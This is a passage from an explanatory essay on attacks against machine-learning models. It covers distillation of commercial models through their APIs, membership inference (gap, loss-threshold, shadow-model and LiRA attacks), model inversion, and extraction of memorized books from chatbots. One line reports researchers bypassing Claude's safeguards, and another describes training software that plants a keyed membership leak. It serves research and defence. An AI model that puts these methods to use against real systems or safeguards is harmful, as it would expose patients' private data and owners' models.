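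Students still pick up their teachers' style, and when they train on reasoning traces, that style includes the method of working. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the student revised its reasoning 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens before training and 0.27 times after. The rate in its training examples, written by Kimi K3, was 0.23. Training on the reasoning can also improve performance considerably. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained students on 10,000 answers from the same teacher. The student solved 67.8% of a set of mathematics problems when the answers included the reasoning, and 31.4% when they didn't. Leaving out the reasoning didn't hurt the student's coding, probably because a program already contains most of the reasoning behind it. For software agents that operate websites, *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities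 Enables Generalization* (2026) found a smaller drop, from 41.5% to 33.6%.

It is less certain how much of this is new ability. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compared small students before and after distillation. Training raised their average score on a single attempt, but never above what the untrained student could reach with several attempts at each problem. Much of the gain may therefore come from students more reliably solving problems they could already solve occasionally. On the hardest test, however, one student did clearly better after training even when both versions had several attempts.

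The best teacher doesn't necessarily produce the best student. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), Kimi K3 scored highest among the teachers (27.0), but its student scored lowest among the students (19.7). *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that very large models were often less effective teachers than a 32-billion-parameter one, and that students seemed to have trouble learning unfamiliar patterns of reasoning. An attacker who pays for the most capable model may therefore get answers that their own model can't learn from well.

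### Estimates of the saving

The most striking figures leave out most of the cost. Mint's *Forget DeepSeek. Large language models are getting cheaper still* describes s1, a reasoning model that American researchers trained for $6 on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. They started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which could already write text and code, and the $6 doesn't include the cost of building it. Similarly, 800,000 answers at 3 cents each would cost $24,000. As with the 3,000 photographs, that should be compared with the cheapest other way of getting the same improvement, not with the $55 million for GPT-4o.

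Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a report by Qwen3's developers, who found that distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that distilled models took 2 to 10 times less computing than comparable small models trained from scratch. But the Qwen3 and Apertus teams owned the teacher models and could use their probabilities for every token, which an API customer usually can't see.

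An outside teacher model sometimes adds nothing. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found that a model trained on its own answers to financial questions scored as well as one taught by a stronger DeepSeek model. Their company publishes the resulting finance model, so it has an interest in the finding.

Epoch AI's overall estimate is the most useful because it covers a broad range of skills. Epoch guesses that distillation can bring a developer very close to the leading models with several times less computing, but doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. On the MATH test, models distilled from R1 did as well as models that had used roughly hundreds of times more computing, but on GPQA the advantage was only several-fold.

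Epoch AI calls this evidence "patchy". One of its examples is the open model Olmo 3, which outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of that training.

The student's developer also has to do some expensive work itself. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert points out that large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which no teacher can supply. He calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged", with big gains where a company has no training system of its own. Buying answers also lets a company that can't get enough chips use someone else's computing power.

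Estimates of the time saved are less certain. Researchers put Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In February, Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial or that anyone could easily measure how many months it saved. But that was in response to Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges, and by September the company had counted more than 180 million messages in five months.

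Owners can also raise the attacker's costs. Anthropic now charges for requests that Claude refuses because it detects distillation. If Claude refused nine requests in ten, each useful answer would cost ten times the normal price. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that the company's new measures have together cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

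ByteDance's experience after giving up distillation is some of the better evidence that it saves something. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because the method could at best keep narrowing the gap with the leaders. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result.

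## How does membership inference differ?

In membership inference, the attacker wants to know whether a record was in the training set, and often already has its correct label. The attacker looks for signs that the model performs better on the record than it would have without training on it. These signs are usually strongest in models that overfit, meaning they do much better on their training data than on new data. Most attacks against large language models have done only a little better than guessing. Membership inference fails if a model behaves the same way on training data and new data, but a rival can still collect that model's labels and copy it.

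### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game. The version in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) builds on an earlier one in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). With the clinic and the insurer as the players, it goes like this:

1. The clinic draws a training set from a large population of lesion photographs and trains its classifier.
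2. It flips a fair coin. On heads it picks a photograph from the training set, and on tails it draws a new one from the same population.
3. It gives the insurer the photograph and the correct finding.
4. The insurer queries the classifier as it likes. It may also draw other photographs from the population.
5. The insurer guesses whether the photograph is a member, meaning that it was in the training set.

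The insurer has the label by step 3, before it sends any queries. A rival that wanted labels would have no reason to continue.

Both kinds of photograph come from the same population, so the picture alone contains no clue to how the coin fell. Any success above 50% has to come from the model. Yeom and colleagues measure that success as the attacker's advantage:

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

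The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack has an advantage of almost exactly 1.

Membership in the game applies to records, not people. If the clinic trained on one photograph of a patient and the insurer holds a different photograph of the same person, the correct answer is "non-member", even though the person was a patient.

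### Guessing from right and wrong answers

The simplest attack is to guess "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly. Suppose the clinic's classifier is right on 99% of its training photographs and 90% of other photographs, and the insurer tests 1,000 of each.

| | Classifier right: guess "member" | Classifier wrong: guess "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members | 990 | 10 |
| 1,000 non-members | 900 | 100 |

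The true-positive rate is 99%, but the false-positive rate is 90%. Of the 1,890 photographs that the insurer calls members, only 990 are, so the precision of a "member" guess is 52%. Across "member" and "non-member" guesses together, the insurer is right 54.5% of the time.

The advantage is 9 percentage points, which equals the gap between the classifier's training and test accuracies. Yeom and colleagues proved that this equality always holds for this attack, so any classifier that overfits leaks some membership information. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) calls this attack the gap attack and uses it as the baseline for more sophisticated methods.

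Even 52% is an overestimate, because it assumes that half the photographs are members. If the insurer screens 10,000 applicants and 100 of them are in the training set, the attack flags 99 members and 8,910 other people, so about 1% of the people flagged are members.

The insurer learns more from a photograph the classifier gets wrong than from one it gets right. In the table, 100 of the 110 photographs it gets wrong are non-members, so the insurer can be about 91% sure that such a photograph was not in the training set. But this only helps the insurer rule people out, and it was hoping to identify patients.

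### The loss threshold

An attacker who can see confidence scores can run a finer test by computing the loss, −ln(p), where p is the score the model gives to the correct class. Training lowers the loss on the training set, so members tend to have lower losses than other records. The attacker picks a threshold and guesses "member" for every record whose loss is below it. Carlini and colleagues attribute this attack to Yeom's team.

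Against an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, with another 25,000 pictures as non-members, the attack was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the highest losses, its guess of "non-member" was always right. But among the 1% with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time, because an easy picture gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

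Carlini and colleagues use this to argue against average accuracy as a measure. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a threat to anyone. They recommend fixing a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and reporting the share of members the attack finds at that rate, which is zero for the loss threshold.

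### Shadow models

An attacker can also learn what membership looks like by training models of its own. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits this idea to Shokri and colleagues, who introduced membership inference against machine-learning models. The attack runs as follows:

1. Collect data that resembles the target's training set.
2. Train several "shadow models" that imitate the target, each on a random part of this data.
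3. Query each shadow model on records it trained on and on records it did not, and save the outputs.
4. Train a separate classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
5. Query the target on the record in question and run the output through that classifier.

A shadow model resembles the rival's substitute model but has a different purpose. The rival builds a substitute to reproduce the target's answers, whereas the insurer builds shadow models with known training sets to see how training on a record changes a model.

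When Carlini and colleagues reran this attack, it identified 0.3% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, hardly better than the loss threshold. The attack still applies the same rule to every record of a class, whether the record is easy or hard.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) sets a separate standard for each record. It compares the target model's score on a photograph with the same photograph's scores from models that were trained on it and models that were not.

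1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the photograph in the training set and half without.
2. Record each model's score for the correct class and convert it to log-odds, which makes the scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models.
4. Query the target and convert its score in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve. Guess "member" if the ratio is above a threshold, which the attacker sets high to avoid false positives.

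Suppose the clinic's classifier gives the correct finding a score of 0.99 on two photographs, which is 4.6 in log-odds. The first shows an unusual lesion. Shadow models average 4 on it when they have trained on it and 2 when they have not, each with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 4.6 is then about 25 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. The second photograph shows an ordinary mole, for which the averages are 5 and 4.8 with the same standard deviation. The ratio is then 0.94, which is almost no evidence either way. A loss threshold would treat the two photographs identically because the classifier's loss is the same on both.

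Carlini and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All three methods used query access that returned confidence scores.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: guesses correct | CIFAR-10: members found | CIFAR-100: guesses correct | CIFAR-100: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri's shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
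| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

"Members found" is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's average accuracy is only about four points better than the others', but it confidently identifies members that they miss. If it did equally well on skin photographs, the insurer with 10,000 applicants would flag about 8 of the 100 members and 10 other people. At a stricter threshold, LiRA finds 2.2% of members with a false-positive rate of 0.001%, so the insurer would flag about two members and probably nobody else.

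A membership inference attacker does most of the work on their own computers. The CIFAR tests used 256 shadow models, which took about six minutes each to train, though using more than 64 brought little improvement. The attacker sent the target at most 18 queries per picture, using slightly shifted and mirrored versions, and one query per picture was enough to find 5.6% of members. The rival's 50,000 uploads would be much more noticeable in the clinic's logs than these few queries per picture.

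LiRA's main practical requirement is suitable data for training its shadow models. The attack worked equally well when this data shared no records with the target's training set, but less well when the data came from a different source. An insurer without labelled lesion photographs might get the labels from the clinic's own API, committing oracle abuse to attempt membership inference.

Some records are much more exposed to membership inference than others. When Carlini and colleagues added unusual pictures to a training set, those were easier to detect than typical ones, and deliberately mislabelled pictures were the easiest. A model is unlikely to label a picture of a cat as a truck unless it trained on that mistake. In the clinic's case, patients with rare conditions would probably be at the greatest risk.

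Vulnerability is also less closely tied to overfitting than one would expect from the gap attack. More overfitted CIFAR-10 models were generally more vulnerable, but some models with the same gap between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in how many members LiRA found. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the ratio of test loss to training loss is closely related to LiRA's success. That is plausible because loss depends on confidence, which can differ greatly between models with the same accuracy.

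### Attacks with labels only

If the clinic returned only the finding, the insurer could not calculate a loss, but it could measure how far it had to alter the photograph before the finding changed. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports that members lie further from the boundary between classes than non-members.

The clinic's small logistic regression shows why distance from the decision boundary can stand in for confidence. Its log-odds of melanoma are 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. At (1, 0) they are 2.5, and the nearest point on the boundary is (0, 0.5), a distance of 1.12. At (0.5, 0.5) they are 1, and the nearest boundary point is (0.1, 0.7), a distance of 0.45. In both cases, the distance is the log-odds divided by √5, the length of the weight vector (2, −1). Measuring distances therefore gives the same information as seeing the scores, up to a constant factor. Choquette-Choo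 and colleagues hypothesized that a similar relationship would hold for deep networks.

One method measures a record's distance from the model's decision boundary, using the kind of boundary search that can also find an evading input. A cruder method adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays the same. For images, a third method rotates or shifts the picture slightly and checks whether the model still classifies it correctly.

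On CIFAR-100, the boundary method guessed correctly 88.0% of the time, against 88.1% for an attack that used full confidence scores. The gap attack got 83.5%, so most of the success came from noticing which pictures the model misclassified. The researchers deliberately used models that had small training sets and overfitted badly, to compare the two kinds of access where membership inference was known to work.

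In a test on CIFAR-10, the boundary method needed about 2,500 queries per picture to match the attack that uses scores. With fewer than 300 queries per picture, random noise worked better. The 2,500 queries cost only about 25 cents, but the rival labelling photographs needs just one query for each. *OSLO* (2024) reports that existing label-only attacks find few members at low false-positive rates, so their high average accuracy may exaggerate the threat.

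### Early results on language models

For a language model, the record is a text. The attacker computes the average loss over the text's tokens, which requires the probability the model assigned to each token. An ordinary chatbot customer usually doesn't see these probabilities, so most of the tests below assume an attacker who can see more than the clinic's outsiders can.

The main refinements try to correct for text that would be easy to predict even if the model had not trained on it. One divides the loss by the text's size after zlib compression, since repetitive text compresses well. Another, Min-k%, uses only the least probable tokens. A third subtracts a different language model's loss on the same text.

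Researchers usually report results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. AUC is another average measure, with the weakness that Carlini and colleagues criticized.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have public training data and up to 12 billion parameters. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 in any domain except code from GitHub, where the best result was 0.72. On a mixture of all domains, the loss attack scored 0.513 against the largest model.

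Duan and colleagues suggest two main reasons. First, developers typically train large language models on enormous amounts of text about once, whereas earlier attacks succeeded on models trained on the same data more than ten times. Second, a text outside the training set (a non-member) may still consist largely of phrases that appear in it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in their Wikipedia non-members also appeared somewhere in the training data. Conversely, when they changed a few tokens of a member, the attacks confidently classified it as a non-member, although a changed comma would matter little to someone worried about a leaked medical note.

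### Benchmarks that gave the answer away

Some earlier papers had reported much better results, often because their tests broke the rule that members and non-members must come from the same population. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onward as non-members. An attacker can separate the two groups by topic.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, separated members from non-members with a classifier that used only which words a text contained and never queried the language model. According to *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the classifier found 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack on that benchmark. A published attack can score well on such a test without extracting any membership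 information. Such an attack would still count as a membership attack under the loose definition in the 2019 NIST draft.

Cleaning the data can introduce the same flaw. Some researchers removed non-members that overlapped with the training set, but the remaining non-members then differed slightly from the members. Wang and colleagues cite a word-counting classifier that reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on parts of one such benchmark.

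Their own solution was to use a Pythia model partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data beforehand, so the texts already used in training and those not yet used came from the same distribution. Word-counting classifiers failed on this split, as expected. The six real attacks also failed, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a very weak signal like the one Duan and colleagues found, but not a strong one.

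### Stronger attacks and fairer tests

None of those six attacks was LiRA, which takes too much compute to run against a large language model because every shadow model is another language model. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran it against models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions.

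Training repeatedly on the same data helped the attacker. For a model with 140 million parameters, it raised the AUC from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Texts that the model processed late in training were also easier to detect than early ones, probably because later training partly overwrote the traces of the early texts.

Hayes and colleagues then tested whether the individual guesses could be trusted. They trained 127 models on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random order, and ran LiRA on each. The AUC was steady at about 0.75, but many verdicts on individual texts changed from model to model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct "member" verdicts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the 127 models. If the same holds for classifiers like the clinic's, the insurer might correctly identify a patient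 but have got it wrong had the clinic shuffled its photographs differently, which matters if anyone wants to use the verdict as evidence.

The broadest test so far is *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A word-counting classifier scored 0.50 on the matched data. The best attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of them was the old zlib method, which beat every newer attack that needed no labelled examples. Such attacks averaged 0.58. When the researchers deliberately stopped matching the two groups, some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42, which is a good reason to distrust any result from an unmatched test.

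Purpose-built mathematics problems were an exception. The more effective attacks averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 0.90 on a version with worked solutions. They scored only 0.61 on forum discussions of mathematics, so the subject wasn't the cause. Repetition wasn't the cause either, since the average worked solution appeared in the training data only 1.25 times. Membership inference may therefore be more useful for checking whether a developer trained on particular exam questions than for proving that it used a particular web page.

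An attacker who suspects that a whole collection was used to train a model can also combine the weak signals from many texts, which is called dataset inference. Membership inference remains unreliable for single texts from the open web, and an outsider who sees only a chatbot's replies has less information than any of these researchers had.

### Copying without a membership leak

Suppose the clinic's classifier responded to training photographs and new ones exactly the same way, with the same range of scores and the same resistance to small changes. Any rule the insurer tried would then flag equal shares of members and non-members, so its true-positive rate would equal its false-positive rate and its advantage would be zero.

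It would make little difference to the rival if the classifier were equally accurate on photographs it was trained on and on new ones. At 90% accuracy, it would still return correct findings for about 45,000 of the rival's 50,000 photographs. Likewise, the three queries that recover the small logistic regression work whether or not the model has overfitted.

Equal accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this protection, because a model can leak membership through inputs that nobody normally sends. Yeom and colleagues showed how malicious training software could plant such a leak. For each training record, the software adds a scrambled version with a label computed from a secret key. An accomplice who knows the key scrambles a record in the same way, queries the model and checks whether it returns the expected label. With two possible labels and 20 checks, a record outside the training set would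 pass them all by luck about once in a million times. The model performs almost normally on ordinary inputs, so comparing its training and test accuracy would not reveal the leak. Differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on the whole model, would rule out a leak this precise.

In the ordinary case, where the software is not malicious, better generalization can weaken the gap attack while making the model more useful to the rival. If a classifier is right on 99% of its training photographs and 70% of new ones, the gap attack has an advantage of 29 percentage points, and the rival gets 15,000 wrong findings out of 50,000. If the clinic raises accuracy on new photographs to 95%, the advantage falls to 4 points and the rival gets 2,500 wrong findings.

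## How does model inversion differ?

In model inversion, the attacker works backwards from a model's answers to the inputs behind them. The clinic's third customer, who wants a patient's picture or a personal detail, attempts this. Researchers use the name for two different attacks. Attribute inference starts with a partly known person and fills in a hidden attribute, such as a gene variant. It often reveals little more than a pattern in the whole population, which would apply equally to someone outside the training set. Reconstruction starts with a class label and builds an input that fits it, such as a face to go with a name. The face can be recognizable, but it is usually not a copy of any training photograph.

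### A gene variant from a drug dose

The term "model inversion" comes from a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can lead to a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Genes explain part of the difference, so researchers have built models that predict a patient's dose from age, height, weight, race, other medicines and the variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) fitted a linear regression of this kind to the records of 2,644 patients and tested whether an outsider could use it in reverse, to infer a patient's data from the dose.

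Their attacker has black-box access to the model and knows a patient's actual dose, age, race, height and weight. The attacker also has figures that researchers often publish with such models, namely how common each value of each attribute is and how large the model's errors tend to be. The attack goes as follows:

1. List every way of filling in the attributes the attacker doesn't know, including the gene variant.
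2. Run each completed record through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Weight each record by how common its values are, and by how probable the patient's real dose is given the prediction.
4. Add up the weights for each gene variant and guess the one with the largest total.

In symbols, the total for a variant v is

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · ∏ᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the completed records x that contain v. Here y is the real dose, f(x) is the predicted dose, π is the probability of the real dose given that prediction, and pᵢ is how common the value of attribute i is.

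Suppose the model predicts 42, 33 or 24 milligrams a week for one patient, depending on which of three VKORC1 combinations she has, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9 milligrams. She actually takes 25 milligrams. If the three combinations were equally common, the attacker would put their probabilities at 9%, 37% and 54%, and guess the third.

Always guessing the most common VKORC1 combination would be right for 36% of the patients. The attack was right for up to 58%, only about 5 points below a model trained specifically to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common combination is right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the specially trained model did better. This failure is probably due more to the gene than to the attack.

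### Would it work on a stranger?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to this kind of result in a 2016 blog post, "Statistical inference considered harmful", which *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* (Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang, 2022) lists as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. He argued that much of what the attacker infers follows from a true correlation in the population. VKORC1 affects warfarin doses in people generally, so anyone who knows this and a patient's dose can make a better guess about the patient's genes, whether or not that patient's record was in the training data.

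Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people have a hidden attribute, and that a model gives a certain output for 60% of them and for 20% of the other 800. The output then appears for 120 people with the attribute and 160 without it. An attacker who sees this output for someone can raise the estimated probability that the person has the attribute from 20% to 120/280, or 43%. This gain is large, but it is the same whether or not the person was in the training set.

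Suppose the model has overfitted, so that for members the output is six times as likely when the attribute is present as when it is absent. The probability that a member has the attribute rises to 60%, while for a non-member it is still 43%. Only the extra 17 percentage points come from the person being in the training set.

In the warfarin study, the attack on VKORC1 was only 3 points more accurate for patients in the training set than for 853 others. The gap was real, since it persisted on average across 100 different splits of the data. But the attack would probably have achieved most of its gain of up to 22 points against a patient who had never shared their data.

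Some privacy researchers think the rest should not count as a leak. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, give the example of Mr. S, a smoker. Medical studies have established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows he smokes can infer that his risk is high. The studies did not violate his privacy, and to say they did would be to "define science to be a privacy attack". According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), if one measures privacy loss by comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after a data release, every general finding counts as a violation.

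Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested the objection in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* Imputation is the routine statistical task of predicting a record's missing attribute from its known ones. Using census data and Texas hospital data, Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation with attacks that also query a model trained on the records.

| Correct guesses | Census: gender | Census: race | Texas: gender | Texas: ethnicity |
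|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation, no model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Best black-box attack | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The best attack did slightly better than imputation, but it included imputation, multiplying the imputed probability of each value by the model's confidence in the correct class. When the researchers used the model's confidence alone, the attack predicted race correctly 6% of the time. They conclude that earlier attribute inference attacks reveal no more than an attacker could work out without the model, given the same knowledge of the population.

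### Knowledge the attacker doesn't have

That condition matters a lot, because a real attacker may not know the population well. Jayaraman and Evans therefore varied how many similar records the attacker had. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients in the Texas data who were most likely to be Hispanic.

| Share of the 100 who were Hispanic | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
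| Imputation | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the model hardly helped the attacker, but with 50, access to its internals doubled the attacker's success. The white-box attack looks for neurons whose activity correlates with the sensitive value, and so recovers statistics the attacker could not otherwise get. Jayaraman and Evans argue that this is a privacy risk even though it is no greater for people in the training set than for others. A patient whose condition is revealed will probably mind whether or not her data was used for training.

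However, this is closer to what the rival wants from the clinic, which is general knowledge that the owner paid to collect. I find it hard to call it a leak of training records.

Some models do reveal more about the people in their training data. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes attacks on decision trees that users of the BigML service had published. One tree was trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. Of the 332 people whose answers the researchers used, about 57 had said yes.

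The black-box attack, adapted from the warfarin method, identified about 14 people as cheaters, about 12 of them correctly. A white-box attacker could also see how many training records had followed each path through the tree. With these counts, the attack identified about 12 cheaters with no false positives. On a larger survey of 16,127 people, which asked about pornographic films, the white-box attack again had no false positives, but it found only 0.7% of those who had said yes. About 60% of the black-box attack's positive identifications on that survey were wrong.

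Fredrikson and colleagues then trained new trees on half of the respondents. Precision, the share of accusations that were correct, was as much as 70 percentage points higher for people in the training half than for the others. A correlation in the population can't explain that gap, since both halves came from the same survey. The gap probably arose because a detailed tree trained on a few hundred people has branches that fit only one or two of them.

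### A face from a name

The warfarin method tries every possible value of the unknown attribute, which is impossible for a photograph with thousands of pixels. For faces, Fredrikson and colleagues turned the task into a search for the image that the model scores most highly. They trained three small neural networks to recognize 40 people, using seven greyscale photographs of each. The attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the model's labels, and proceeds as follows:

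1. Start with a blank image.
2. Compute the cost, which is 1 minus the model's score for that name.
3. Work out how the cost would change with each pixel, and adjust all the pixels slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat until the score is high enough or stops improving.

The researchers showed the results to paid workers, who had to pick the same person out of five photographs or say the person was not there. For the simplest network, the workers were right about 75% of the time overall, and the most skilled were right nearly 95% of the time. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. The two more complex networks produced fainter or blurrier faces.

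Step 3 normally requires access to the model's internals. An attacker with confidence scores can estimate the same information by changing one pixel at a time, using about two queries per pixel. This worked in about a minute on the simplest network, but the researchers estimated that recovering one face from either of the other two would take 50 to 80 days.

The imputation objection is much weaker here, because a stranger has no label in the model and the attacker therefore has nothing to maximize. But the attack depends on each class being a single person. The clinic's classes are findings, so the same search would produce something like a typical melanoma, a composite of many patients' lesions that might not resemble any one of them. It would not give the customer a particular patient's picture.

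### Searching a generator's images

The method did not carry over well to larger networks, where many images that look like noise to a person also get high scores. In 2020, *The Secret Revealer* introduced a way round this, which it calls the generative model-inversion attack. The attacker first trains an image generator on public photographs of other people. A generator turns a short list of numbers, w, into a realistic face, G(w). The attacker then searches over these numbers instead of over pixels, so that every candidate looks like a face. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the general form of the search, which looks for the w that minimizes

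−log P(y | G(w)) + λ · L(w).

P(y | G(w)) is the target's score for the person y, and L(w) is a penalty for unrealistic images, with a weight of λ.

The target model guides the choice of face, but much of the resulting image comes from the generator, so the skin texture and background may come more from the public photographs than from the private ones. In NIST's current taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues likewise say that model inversion produces images similar to those in the training set but cannot directly reconstruct the training data.

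Similarity is also hard to measure. Researchers usually train a second classifier on the same private photographs and count a reconstruction as a success if this classifier assigns it to the right person. Ho and colleagues suspected that both classifiers assign many reconstructions to the right person even though the images don't look like that person. They used Gemini 2.0, a Google model, to judge each reconstruction from 27 experimental set-ups against four real photographs.

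| Attack | Private photos | Attacker's public photos | Success by classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | faces from artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | FFHQ | 63.1% | 55.3% |

FaceScrub, CelebA and FFHQ are collections of face photographs, and the rows shown are for particular target networks. No set-up reached 80% when judged by Gemini. The LOMMA rows suggest that results depend heavily on the attacker's own photographs, as they did for the rival's substitute models.

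A control test supports the suspicion. In one set-up, the usual classifier accepted 89% of the reconstructions that did not show the right person, but under 1% of ordinary photographs with a randomly assigned name. Gemini also makes errors. When tested on pairs of real photographs, it matched 94% of the pairs that showed the same person and 4% of those that showed different people. Its 1.6% match rate for the generator trained on artworks is below that 4% false-match rate, so it is no evidence that any of those reconstructions succeeded.

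Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) argue in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that the usual tests can also underestimate the danger. They changed the formula that the PPA attack minimizes and increased its step size tenfold. With white-box access to an undefended network, the attack's success rate rose from 82.3% to 96.9% on FaceScrub and from 45.9% to 69.5% on CelebA.

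These are among the best recent results, but the scores come from the kind of classifier that Ho and colleagues distrust. Smith and colleagues found that the choice of classifier also matters. When they rescored the original attack's FaceScrub images with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, the 82.3% fell to 46.3%. When the target model had also been trained this way, rescoring the same images raised the score from 43.0% to 90.1%. Attackers can therefore do better than the standard attack, but the 96.9% score doesn't measure how many of the faces a friend would recognize.

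### Memorized text

Language models can reveal training data much more directly, by reproducing it. The attacker gives the model the opening of a text, lets it continue, and compares the result with the original. The attacker doesn't need to search for a high-scoring input, because the model outputs the record itself.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few famous books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Most of the models they tested had not memorized most of the books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues repeatedly asked commercial chatbots to continue a book's text. They recovered about 77% of the Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok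 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96%, but only after they bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue.

Nobody could infer a whole novel from general knowledge of novels, so these results are clear evidence about the training data. They are weaker evidence about private records, because a bestseller is copied and quoted all over the web, whereas a leaked medical note might appear in the training data only once.

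Extraction of this kind is also a long way from oracle abuse. The attacker wants the memorized text, not the model's judgement of anything.

### Inversion from labels alone

Model inversion is much closer to oracle abuse when the attack uses only labels. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) presents the first generative attack of this kind. The attack moves a generated face away from the boundary with other classes, on the assumption that a face deep inside the target's region is more typical of that person. In several experiments, its results were close to those of the best white-box attack and far better than those of a rival attack that used confidence scores. Since extra information can't make the task harder, the other attacks of the time were probably weak.

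*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses the target's labels to train surrogate models, then runs white-box attacks on the surrogates. The stage that involves the target is therefore model extraction, and inversion begins only once the attacker has a copy. The attack beat the existing label-only attack by more than 15% on every benchmark tested.

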